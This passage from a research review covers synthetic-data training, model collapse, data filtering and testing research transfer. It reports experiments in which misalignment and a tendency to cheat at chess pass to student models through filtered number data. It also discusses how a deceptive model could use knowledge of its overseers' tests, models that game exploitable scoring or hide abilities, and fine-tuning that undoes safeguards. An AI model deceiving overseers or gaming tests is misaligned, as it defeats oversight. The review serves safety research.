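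Shumailov and colleagues tested this with a 125-million-parameter language model and Wikipedia text. In each round, they fine-tuned the model on text generated by the previous round's model. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. With no original text after the first round, perplexity on real Wikipedia text worsened from 20 to 28. When each round included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

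Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most earlier studies had discarded old data in every round, whereas developers usually add new data to what they have. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. In one comparison, the first model had a prediction loss of 1.82. When new synthetic stories replaced the old data in each round, the loss rose to 2.39 for the fourth model and 2.91 for the tenth. When the researchers added the synthetic stories to the existing data, the fourth model's loss was 1.74, slightly better than the first model's.

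The accumulated dataset was larger, which could have explained the difference, so the researchers also replaced the old data with entirely synthetic stories, using as much text as in the accumulated dataset. The fourth model's loss was 2.18, so the amount of text alone did not prevent the decline.

They also worked out the effect exactly for a simple form of linear regression. If the first model's expected error is E, then the n-th model's expected error is

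- n · E if new data replaces old data
- (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · E if data accumulates.

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error never grows by more than about 64%. Accumulation helps because the data added in round i makes up only 1/i of the total, which limits the influence of its random errors. For the second model, the formulas give an error of 2E without accumulation and 1.25E with it. The 2E figure agrees with an older statistical result, cited in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), that estimates from synthetic data usually have twice the variance of estimates from the real data.

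Other theoretical work is less reassuring. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that mixing in real data does not generally prevent the harm unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models still collapse severely.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. One counts any increase in error as collapse, while another requires the error to grow without limit. They argue that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as developers deleting all their older data, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously. Some of them also worked on the accumulation experiments,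 so this is not an independent assessment. Even in those experiments, the faces generated by image models trained on accumulating data seemed to lose details such as glasses.

Rare cases matter in research because a useful method may appear in only one paper. The laboratory should therefore include all of its human-written papers in every round and check that uncommon topics still appear in the synthetic text. A grader that gives higher scores to typical-looking work would make those topics more likely to disappear.

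### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Generated data can also affect a model in ways that its content does not reveal. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher's traits from data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design:

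1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love an animal, such as owls, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences, without showing it the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The filter in the original experiments removed 23% to 38% of the number data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that student models still chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Cloud and colleagues also found transfer through code and written-out mathematical reasoning. Teacher models fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned passed on their misalignment through number sequences, even after the researchers removed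 numbers with negative associations.

In these experiments, the teacher and student had to come from the same base model. A preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues argue that this is because, when two models start with the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs also moves its weights toward the teacher's, even if the outputs are only numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that the student learns a direction in its internal activity that has an effect like the teacher's instruction. Parts of this direction are specific to one model, which would explain why transfer to other models is less reliable.

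Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the role of the shared base model using small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. The table shows how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and how much stronger their preference typically was.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
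|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base model is therefore not strictly necessary, but transfer is much weaker without one.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Many of the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they called it a fragile artefact of LoRA. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a learning rate tuned for each adapter size and found that the smallest adapter produced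 the strongest transfer. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats, students with the smallest adapter named cats as their favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% when all the weights were trained.

Feng and colleagues attribute this to regularization, which is anything that limits how freely training can change a model. Penalizing large weight changes and using more varied training data also strengthened transfer. Tang and colleagues found transfer in a small model even when they trained all its weights, so transfer does not require LoRA.

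Nief and colleagues' finding about prompts is a better reason to think the effect is fragile. In one experiment, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) used in its training. With an empty system prompt, the rate fell to 12.9%, close to the 8.9% before training. A test that uses a different system prompt from training could therefore miss a trait the student has acquired.

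### From animals to abilities and cheating

Hidden transfer can pass on a skill as well as a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters, raising its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. They then had this teacher answer 11,000 ordinary instructions and filtered out anything related to counting letters or spelling. A fresh copy of the original model trained on these answers reached 59.8% accuracy. In another version of the experiment, the student reached 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%.

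The model could already count letters to some extent. To test transfer of a new ability, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which no pretraining text could have described. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn this well. A student trained on unrelated text from the teacher explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. The transfer only worked when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. A student trained on the words alone learned the answer format but explained none of the variation.

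The researchers also steered a teacher to cheat in a chess game that it could not win fairly, then had it generate number sequences. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on those sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. So a tendency to cheat at a task can spread through data unrelated to the task.

Gisler and colleagues' own experiment is closer to how the laboratory might use synthetic data, because the teacher paraphrased human-readable sentences. They instructed the teacher to love an animal and gave it sentences about other subjects. A second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. Students' preference still rose by 19.1 percentage points for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles. The effects for elephants and wolves were under three points, and the effect for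 owls was not statistically significant.

Preferences transferred even through sentences that criticised the animal. When a teacher model that preferred dolphins faithfully paraphrased insults about them, the preference for dolphins among students trained on the paraphrases rose by 18.1 points. An EntiGraph corpus could therefore be accurate in every sentence and still pass on traits of the model that wrote it, at least when the student and that model share a base model.

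### Why the generating model must be trustworthy

Filtering the content of generated data may not be enough to make it safe. The laboratory also needs good reason to trust the model that produced it. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model generated each part of a dataset and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. Testing is harder when a trait appears only in some situations. Dubiński and colleagues give the example of a model that behaves well in most uses but cheats on tests with exploitable scoring. An evaluator would miss the cheating unless they gave the model such a test.

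The same caution applies to a model that writes none of the text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own training text, but Tang and colleagues found that the teacher still passed on its preferences through its probabilities. Feng and colleagues studied logit-linear selection, in which a model with a biased instruction only picks examples from an existing set of preference comparisons. Students trained on those examples can also acquire the bias. A laboratory that uses a language model to choose the best human-written examples therefore has to trust that model too.

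Using a generator with a different base model should weaken hidden transfer, but its text can still contain ordinary errors and biases. Preferences have also passed between model families through written answers that remained after filtering. Feng and colleagues report that these answers often retained subtle traces that people or language models could identify, so careful inspection is still useful.

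Most of this evidence concerns animal preferences and deliberately implanted traits, and the size of the effect varies widely. The evidence doesn't show how often harmful traits spread in ordinary training. The risk is probably greatest when a laboratory generates the data with an earlier version of its own model, because that model is likely to share a base model with the student.

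## What human-generated data from the target domain adds

Most synthetic data begins with human work. EntiGraph needed the original articles, and a grader needs someone to establish what a good answer looks like. Researchers can measure what this work contributes by adding it to a model's training, or removing it, and comparing the model's performance with and without it.

### Specialised models and general ones

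In 2023, Bloomberg ran an early large test of adding domain data by training BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model, from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. It beat open models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Xianzhi Li et al., 2023) compared its published scores with those of GPT-4, a general model. On questions that require calculations from financial reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT got 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people and organisations in financial documents.

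Something similar happened in medicine. Med-PaLM 2, which Google fine-tuned for medicine, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori, Lee and colleagues got 90.2% from GPT-4 through better prompting alone.

The models in these comparisons differ in much more than specialisation. A fairer test compares a specialised model with the general model it started from, as Jeong, Garg and colleagues did for open medical models in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024). They chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt that suits the medical version can make the general one look worse than it is. With three examples in the prompt, the medical versions did better in 12.1% of comparisons, about equally well in 49.8% and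 worse in 38.2%.

The 4-billion-parameter version of Google's MedGemma (2025) scored 64.4% on MedQA, against 50.7% for the general model it started from. The 27-billion-parameter version scored 87.7%, against 74.9%. But the training data included exam questions like those in MedQA, and a larger model supplied some of the answers, so not all of the gain can be attributed to human medical writing.

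General models have usually had a lot of domain training too. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains and lists financial research among the main improvements. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model scored 64.4 on a test of financial analysis over scanned documents, the best result of any model. A general model beating a specialised one at finance doesn't show that financial data is unnecessary, because the general model's developer may have used more of it.

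In two results from November 2026, general models did work usually done by specialised systems. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that GPT-6.2 had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so domain data still contributed through these tools. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

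Both results show how much general training can now achieve, but not what more domain data would add. Measuring that would require giving a second copy of the same model extra training in proteins or robotics and testing it on the same tasks. The protein result does suggest that the laboratory in the young specialty could sensibly use a general model for planning and coding, and smaller tools built on the field's own data for the parts of the work that depend on that data.

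### How few good labels can be enough

A laboratory that already has a capable general model may need very little of its specialists' time to elicit the model's knowledge. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) treats this as a budgeting problem, with assumed prices of $1 for a reliable label and 10 cents for an unreliable one. A small Qwen model produced the unreliable labels. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the unreliable labels first and then on the reliable ones, using yes-or-no versions of standard language tests.

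The best way to spend the money changed with the budget:

| Budget | Best average accuracy | Share of labels that should be cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | All |
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

With $65, the laboratory could buy only 65 reliable labels, which is too few to train on, while 650 cheap ones would at least improve the model. After enough cheap labels, the model has learned most of what it can from them, and further money is better spent on reliable ones. Once the budget covers a few thousand reliable labels, the cheap ones are no longer worth buying.

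Mallen and Belrose also tried ways to get more accuracy from each label. Putting two examples in the prompt during fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. Accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the fine-tuning labels but hardly at all on whether the two prompt examples were labeled correctly, which suggests that the prompt examples mainly help the model identify the task. Another method asked for reliable labels only on the questions where the model was least sure after a first round of training. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of $257, but the specialists would have to wait for that first round to finish.

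Larger models needed fewer labels. On a yes-or-no version of MMLU, 256 or 1,024 reliable labels brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter Llama model knew, but did not consistently bring out what the 8-billion-parameter version knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. Its size may not be the only reason, because OpenAI had already trained it to answer questions.

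A thousand yes-or-no labels carry at most 1,000 bits of information, so a model can't have learned much science from them. They can only have shown which parts of its existing knowledge were relevant. This is encouraging for the laboratory, since a hundred specialists could label a thousand simple items by doing ten each. But the tests covered subjects that are common in pretraining text, and the answers were never in serious dispute. The price of the cheap labels also leaves out the 8,000 correct labels that Mallen and Belrose first used to fine-tune the small model, which the laboratory doesn't have. People with some general training in science might be able to do the labeling in place of the small model.

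Full demonstrations contain much more information than labels, and a small number of them can also have a large effect. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. People judged its answers to be as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. As with the labels, the model must already have had most of the ability. Demonstrations can also unlock an ability that a model is deliberately hiding, as a later section discusses.

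Demonstrations can also do harm. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on an earlier Moonshot model that handles both text and images, found that adding human-designed visual demonstrations during fine-tuning made the model generalise worse. Fine-tuning on text alone worked better, probably because the model had already learned to connect images with text during pretraining. Reinforcement learning on visual tasks then raised its scores on text-only exams. A demonstration shows one person's way of doing a task, and a model trained to copy it may lose a more flexible approach it already had. The laboratory should therefore test whether its specialists' demonstrations help before asking for thousands of them.

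### What papers leave out

Even a complete set of a field's papers would give a model a skewed picture of research, because papers describe the experiments that worked. They rarely mention failed experiments, drafts in which the main claim was wrong, or the reasons for choosing one question over another. A model trained on papers learns what finished research looks like but has to infer the process that produced it.

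A 2023 proposal would have alignment researchers record the missing material while they work, so that developers could later train models on it. The easiest source to collect is the edit history that online documents already keep. Developers could train a model to predict from a half-finished draft what the author would delete or add next, and use reviewers' comments to train it to respond to criticism. Recorded meetings would capture questions and objections, and recordings of screens and keystrokes would show work in programs that keep no history.

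Researchers could also explain their reasons aloud as they work, since the other recordings don't reliably capture those reasons. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had filmed himself working on a small problem, estimated that narrating an hour of normal work would make it take 10% to 20% longer.

Part of the case for the proposal is that records of alignment research would help mainly with alignment research, whereas AI that speeds up research in general may speed up work on making AI more capable at least as much as work on making it safe. The proposal also includes a preference for imitation over reinforcement learning, on the grounds that a model trained to predict what a person would do next is less likely to game a reward. A limitation acknowledged in the proposal is that such a model would probably level off at or below human ability, though many fast copies could still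 do a great deal of work.

Recording researchers has serious drawbacks. It is intrusive, and some would find it unsettling or distracting. A leak could expose private conversations and unpublished results, including some that are dangerous to publish. Expecting everyone to take part might also drive away the people the field needs.

The evidence that such records would help is indirect. The proposal notes that models answer better when they reason step by step, and that OpenAI trained a model to play Minecraft from videos. Qu's experiments are more relevant. In them, a modest number of worked examples of combining skills got reinforcement learning started, and records of a whole project would be examples of that kind. The records might also help models choose what to try next, which they did poorly in Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method, described in a later section. The *Kimi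 K2.5* result is a reason for caution, and it would be better to start with a trial of a few willing researchers than to record everyone.

AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals' work, as described earlier, which indicates that they value human expertise highly. If they expected training in mathematics and code to carry over to legal work soon, they would have little reason to pay lawyers so much. But the spending doesn't show that they lack examples of professional work, because much of it buys ways to score a model's work. Law and finance lack these, though both have plenty of text. The spending also goes to fields with many paying customers, so it shows little about what the same money would achieve in a specialty with a hundred people.

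### Removing hacking material from a coding model

Removing target-domain data from training can show how much of an ability a model would have gained from other fields anyway, which adding data does not show. In October 2026, Moonshot published a rare comparison of this kind.

Moonshot noticed that Kimi's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as the company scaled up the later stages of training. According to Maier, Moonshot traced this to security material in the data for mid-training (the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company did not want an open model to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

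Moonshot's test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code the attacker chooses. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

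The full training added 57.2 percentage points, and removing the security material took away 9.5, about a sixth. Percentage points understate a loss near the top of a scale, where there is little room to improve. The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. On the scale from educational testing that Kordi and colleagues used, where equal steps multiply the odds of success by the same factor, the removal eliminated about 27% of the gain. On both scales, the model made most of its improvement in hacking without the material that Moonshot had identified as about hacking.

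This is some of the best available evidence of transfer in a large current model, and the transfer is bigger than in most of the reinforcement-learning experiments described earlier. But the two domains are very close, since finding a flaw in a program and fixing one both require tracing what the program does with unexpected input. The model probably learned skills that an attacker needs from some of the remaining coding tasks, however Moonshot labeled them.

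The comparison also can't show how the model would do if it had never read about security. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, and K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. Removing material from later stages doesn't remove what the model learned before them. General coding practice may have brought out security knowledge the model already had, in which case part of the gain is elicitation. The test also supplies the source code and a hint, so it requires less knowledge than attacking an unfamiliar system would.

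Outside testers confirm that the released model is good at hacking. In an evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, the British and American government AI institutes found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The British institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) found that the filtered successor matched an Anthropic model from June 2026 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. These tests did not include the unfiltered version, so only Moonshot's own figures measure the effect of the removal.

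### Removing biology and medicine before a model learns them

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed material from the very start of training. They wanted models that know little about biological weapons, and they measured this with questions on harmless but related topics in virology and laboratory technique. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, after filtering the text in two steps:

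1. A program checks each document against a list of technical terms that a language model drew from 24,453 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in, which covers about 92% of the pretraining text.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that it judges to be about the unwanted topics.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every pretraining document the list had flagged, 8.4% of the total. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

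The models' knowledge was hard to test, because always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46% on the original multiple-choice test. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never shows the model the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge or common sense.

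The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. One suppression method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous topic comes up. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did nothing to restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

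This directly measures what domain data supplies. The models were trained on plenty of other science, but it did not make up for the missing biology papers. Replacing those papers would also be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for creating the collection that included the papers and the test questions, and they think an attacker might find good data harder to get than computing power.

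The filtered models still did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

A higher biology score after training on real papers doesn't prove that a model has learned what the papers say, because training on false biology can raise the score too. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information, expecting that training on the result would lower the models' scores further. Instead, the scores often rose. The researchers suspect that text resembling real biology writing helped the models exploit patterns in the test.

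In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) weakened medical ability in models of many sizes by filtering individual tokens from the training data. This weakened medical ability as much as filtering whole documents did, with less damage to other abilities. The effect was larger in larger models. The largest filtered models were about as good at medicine as unfiltered models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

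This can be consistent with the earlier finding that larger models transfer more. Suppose a filtered model's medical performance levels off, as Barnett's transfer gap would predict, while the unfiltered model keeps improving. The filtered model then falls further behind with every increase in computation, even if it learns as much from other fields as it ever could.

In the most drastic removal of target-domain data so far, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained *talkie*, a 13-billion-parameter model, only on English text from before 1931, so it had never read about a digital computer. Given some example Python programs in its prompt, it could solve a few very simple programming problems. Most of its solutions were single lines or small changes to an example. In one case, it turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus to a minus. It did far worse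 than a similar model trained on modern text. A model therefore seems to gain some ability to follow and adapt a formal procedure from text unrelated to programming, but not nearly enough to program well.

### Why facts and skills respond differently

The result of a given virology experiment appears in only a few documents. If a model never sees them, it can't recover the result by reasoning or from the rest of its training data. By contrast, a model practises tracing errors through a program in every debugging task, so a developer who removes the security tasks leaves many others that exercise the same skill.

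The number of repetitions probably matters as well, since a model needs many varied statements of a fact to learn it. If a fact appears 1,000 times and a filter catches 95% of them, the remaining 50 may be too few. This would explain why a crude filter can work well against facts. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering can work despite errors in the labels used to decide what to remove. The same filter would do little against a skill that a model practises millions of times in documents the filter isn't designed to catch.

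O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction between knowledge and tendencies. Two other groups had filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate, even after safety training. To explain this, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge from a small set of documents, but not on tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which require no precise knowledge. They offer this as speculation, and applying it to skills such as programming goes beyond what they suggest.

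The Kimi result fits that extension but doesn't test it cleanly. Moonshot filtered the data only in the later training stages of a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered all the training data for a much smaller model. O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the model could recall facts from memory, while Moonshot's tasks supplied the source code. A better experiment would be to train a coding model from scratch without any security text and then test it on Moonshot's tasks.

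If the distinction holds, the laboratory's few hundred papers matter most for their facts, which a model can also look up, while skills such as programming and statistics will mostly come from elsewhere. Knowing which results are important is neither a fact that a search could find nor a skill that people outside the specialty practise. None of these removal experiments measured anything like it, so the case for collecting specialists' judgements and working records rests on the weaker evidence from adding data.

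### Whether to remove alignment research

When the domain is alignment, some people want to keep its data away from models altogether. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, a 2023 essay, argues that a misaligned model would need to know several things to deceive its developers: that it is a model in training, how training changes it, how to tell training from real use, what its overseers look for, and how tools that read its internal activity might expose it. The essay also argues that a model could not work all this out from scratch, and that much of it is on the internet.

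The proposed remedy is to leave out the main online forums for alignment research and published machine-learning papers. The essay estimates that this would remove about 80% of the material, because it is so concentrated. One reader objected that dropping whole sites was too crude and suggested having a language model pick out narrow topics to remove, such as how developers will test AI systems for deception.

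The essay accepts the objection that a model that has never read any alignment research will be bad at doing it. This matters because several plans for making advanced AI safe, including Carlsmith's, depend on AI doing much of the research. The essay proposes that developers first train the model without the material and test whether it is safe. They would fine-tune it on alignment research only if they were satisfied with the results, and they would monitor it closely. They would never show it the exact procedures they use to catch misaligned models.

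Another objection is that machine-learning papers may improve a model's general reasoning, as code seems to. The essay argues that the alignment forums, at least, are too small a part of the training data for this to matter much, but it is more tentative about the papers. It also discusses whether a very capable model could infer whatever is missing, and argues that nobody knows and that trying has little downside.

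*Deep Ignorance* appeared later and supports the first step of this plan. The details of a particular safety test are precise facts from a few documents, which is the kind of knowledge that filtering suppressed. But the paper also suggests that the later step would be harder. Training on 305 million tokens of biology did not restore what the filter had removed, so a few million tokens of alignment papers might not restore what this plan filters out. Restating the papers in many ways, as EntiGraph does, could help, and a larger model might learn more from the same text.

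The laboratory could also leave the model's weights alone and put the papers in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for dangerous biology, where a company could give its model access to a restricted database only when the model is working with trusted users. A model that does alignment research could then read the field's papers without having any record of how its developers test it. This works only while the developers control what the model reads. Most research assistants need to search the web, which makes anything public available to them again.

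Filtering also wouldn't remove a tendency to deceive. People deceive each other in novels, histories and court records, and a model can learn how from any of them. At most, the filter would deprive a deceptive model of specific information about its overseers. It could also leave the model with less understanding of how to run and interpret experiments on AI systems, which is a large part of what developers want it for. Developers would also have to decide on the filter before pretraining, long before any test could show whether the model is safe enough to be given the filtered-out research.

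## Testing transfer when the target task cannot be graded

A laboratory that trains a model on mathematics can test whether the model's programming improved, but it has no comparable test for whether the model now chooses better research questions in a young specialty. Specialists can score the model's proposals, but if their judgement has systematic flaws, higher scores could reflect more persuasive proposals rather than better ones. The λ term in the 2010 error bound raised the same problem, since nobody can estimate it without target labels. The laboratory has to use tasks that somebody can grade to infer whether transfer succeeded.

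### The true task and the training proxy

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which developers want the model to do, from the training proxy, a related task that is easier to grade and that developers train the model on instead. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. The training proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations, which is easy to grade because the results are already known. The tasks seem similar, and a model that predicts well may have learned a lot about what drives model behaviour, which should also help it design experiments.

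For this to work, three claims have to hold:

1. Good performance on the proxy reliably indicates good performance on the true task.
2. This link survives the change from training to real use.
3. The performance itself survives that change.

In the honesty example, there would be no link between the two tasks to begin with if the model predicted well only because it had learned the habits of people who write evaluations. A link that held for the short questions in existing evaluations could still fail for long research projects. The model might also do worse at both tasks on unfamiliar material. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about changes between training and use, because developers can continue training on data from real use. That training would not establish the original link, which nobody can check directly.

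A proxy also inherits the flaws of the evaluations behind it. If the existing evaluations only catch lies about general knowledge, a model could predict all their results and still fail to predict when models lie to gain an advantage. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the proxy "is no better than your alignment evaluations". This may be too strong when the evaluations make random mistakes, since students in the weak-to-strong experiments outperformed supervisors whose errors were hard to imitate. But training on the results can't teach a model about a kind of dishonesty that the evaluations never test for.

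Researchers have built proxies for research judgement. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model can tell from descriptions of two research ideas which one works better on a set of benchmarks. The answers come from published papers. The test has 1,585 verified examples, each with at least one idea published after the base model's training data ends. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on a similar task match or beat leading general models.

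For the laboratory, the true task would be deciding what to work on. The proxy covers only ideas that someone thought worth trying and publishing, and it counts the idea with the higher benchmark score as better. The 2026 paper acknowledges that it doesn't yet have experiments showing how much its model would help researchers choose ideas, and it covers only language-processing research.

### Judging the work and judging how it was made

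Carlsmith distinguishes between output-focused evaluation, which examines a piece of work, and process-focused evaluation, which examines how it was produced. A physicist can evaluate a string theory textbook by checking its claims. Someone who can't follow the physics can still consider the authors' reputations and whether other physicists reviewed the book.

Most real judgements combine the two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a manager's code review can catch innocent bugs but not bugs that an employee has hidden on purpose. The review is enough if the manager has good reason to think the employee isn't hiding anything. The specialists mostly know that their colleagues are trying to do good research. They have much less evidence that a model is, so a review that works for human papers may be too weak for the model's.

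Tests of transfer mostly provide evidence about the training process. The laboratory observes how models trained in a certain way perform on tasks it can grade, then decides how far to trust the same training on tasks it can't. Tools for reading a model's internal activity could add evidence about what the model is trying to do.

How much evidence the laboratory can get depends on the kind of work. Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it:

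- In "number go up" work, success means improving a precise metric, such as how well a model predicts text.
- In normal science, people have to judge whether an experiment was useful and how to interpret it, but further experiments or mathematical checks can expose their mistakes.
- In conceptual research, such as philosophy and speculation about the distant future, people can only think and argue about the work, and no answer arrives in time to settle the matter.

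These categories don't depend on how much insight the work takes. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because people could test its predictions. Work can also change category. Some ideas about deceptive models were purely theoretical until models became capable enough for experiments.

The evidence about transfer is weaker for some kinds of work than for others. Most of the experiments described so far used tasks with a metric or an answer key, so researchers could measure small differences on hundreds of questions. In normal science, the graders add a lot of noise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two trials in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the papers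 accepted by one committee would have been rejected by a second. A laboratory that compared two proxies by reviewers' scores would therefore need many papers to detect a modest difference.

More reviewers would reduce this noise, but they would not fix a mistake that all of them make. Such shared mistakes are the main danger in conceptual research, where experts have long disagreed and nothing forces them to correct themselves. Carlsmith points out that philosophers agree more about whether an argument is good than about which conclusions are true, so some tests on narrow questions are still possible.

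Carlsmith places much of alignment research in normal science and is fairly optimistic about evaluating it. Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic, because even a routine search for bad behaviour requires choices about which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what the model did, and these choices affect the final judgement of whether the model is safe. They also doubt that later experiments will correct mistakes in time. Experiments and a better theory eventually forced physicists to give up the aether, the medium they had thought carried light waves, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone found the error.

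### Extrapolating from easier levels

One of Carlsmith's proposals is to test whether training transfers from easier problems to harder ones. If people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it would also do well at level 3. For the laboratory, the levels might be textbook exercises, replications of published results and new research.

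In the easy-to-hard experiments described earlier, transfer tended to weaken as the difference in difficulty grew, so success across one step in difficulty may not carry over to a larger one. Testing more levels would show how fast transfer declines, but the laboratory would still have to extrapolate beyond the last level it can grade.

The trend may also break at level 3. As with the rival concepts described earlier, levels 1 and 2 may not distinguish correct answers from answers that convince the specialists, so a model that had learned to convince them could pass the level 2 test and still fail at level 3. The test also assumes that the model isn't deliberately misleading its testers. The next section discusses that possibility.

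### Asking for results that the model has not seen

Another test is to withhold existing research from the model's training data and ask the model to rediscover it. Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, suggests excluding data from after 2020 and checking whether AI agents find the key results of major fields, including alignment research from 2020 to 2025. The laboratory could train copies of its model on different proxies and see which copy rediscovers the most.

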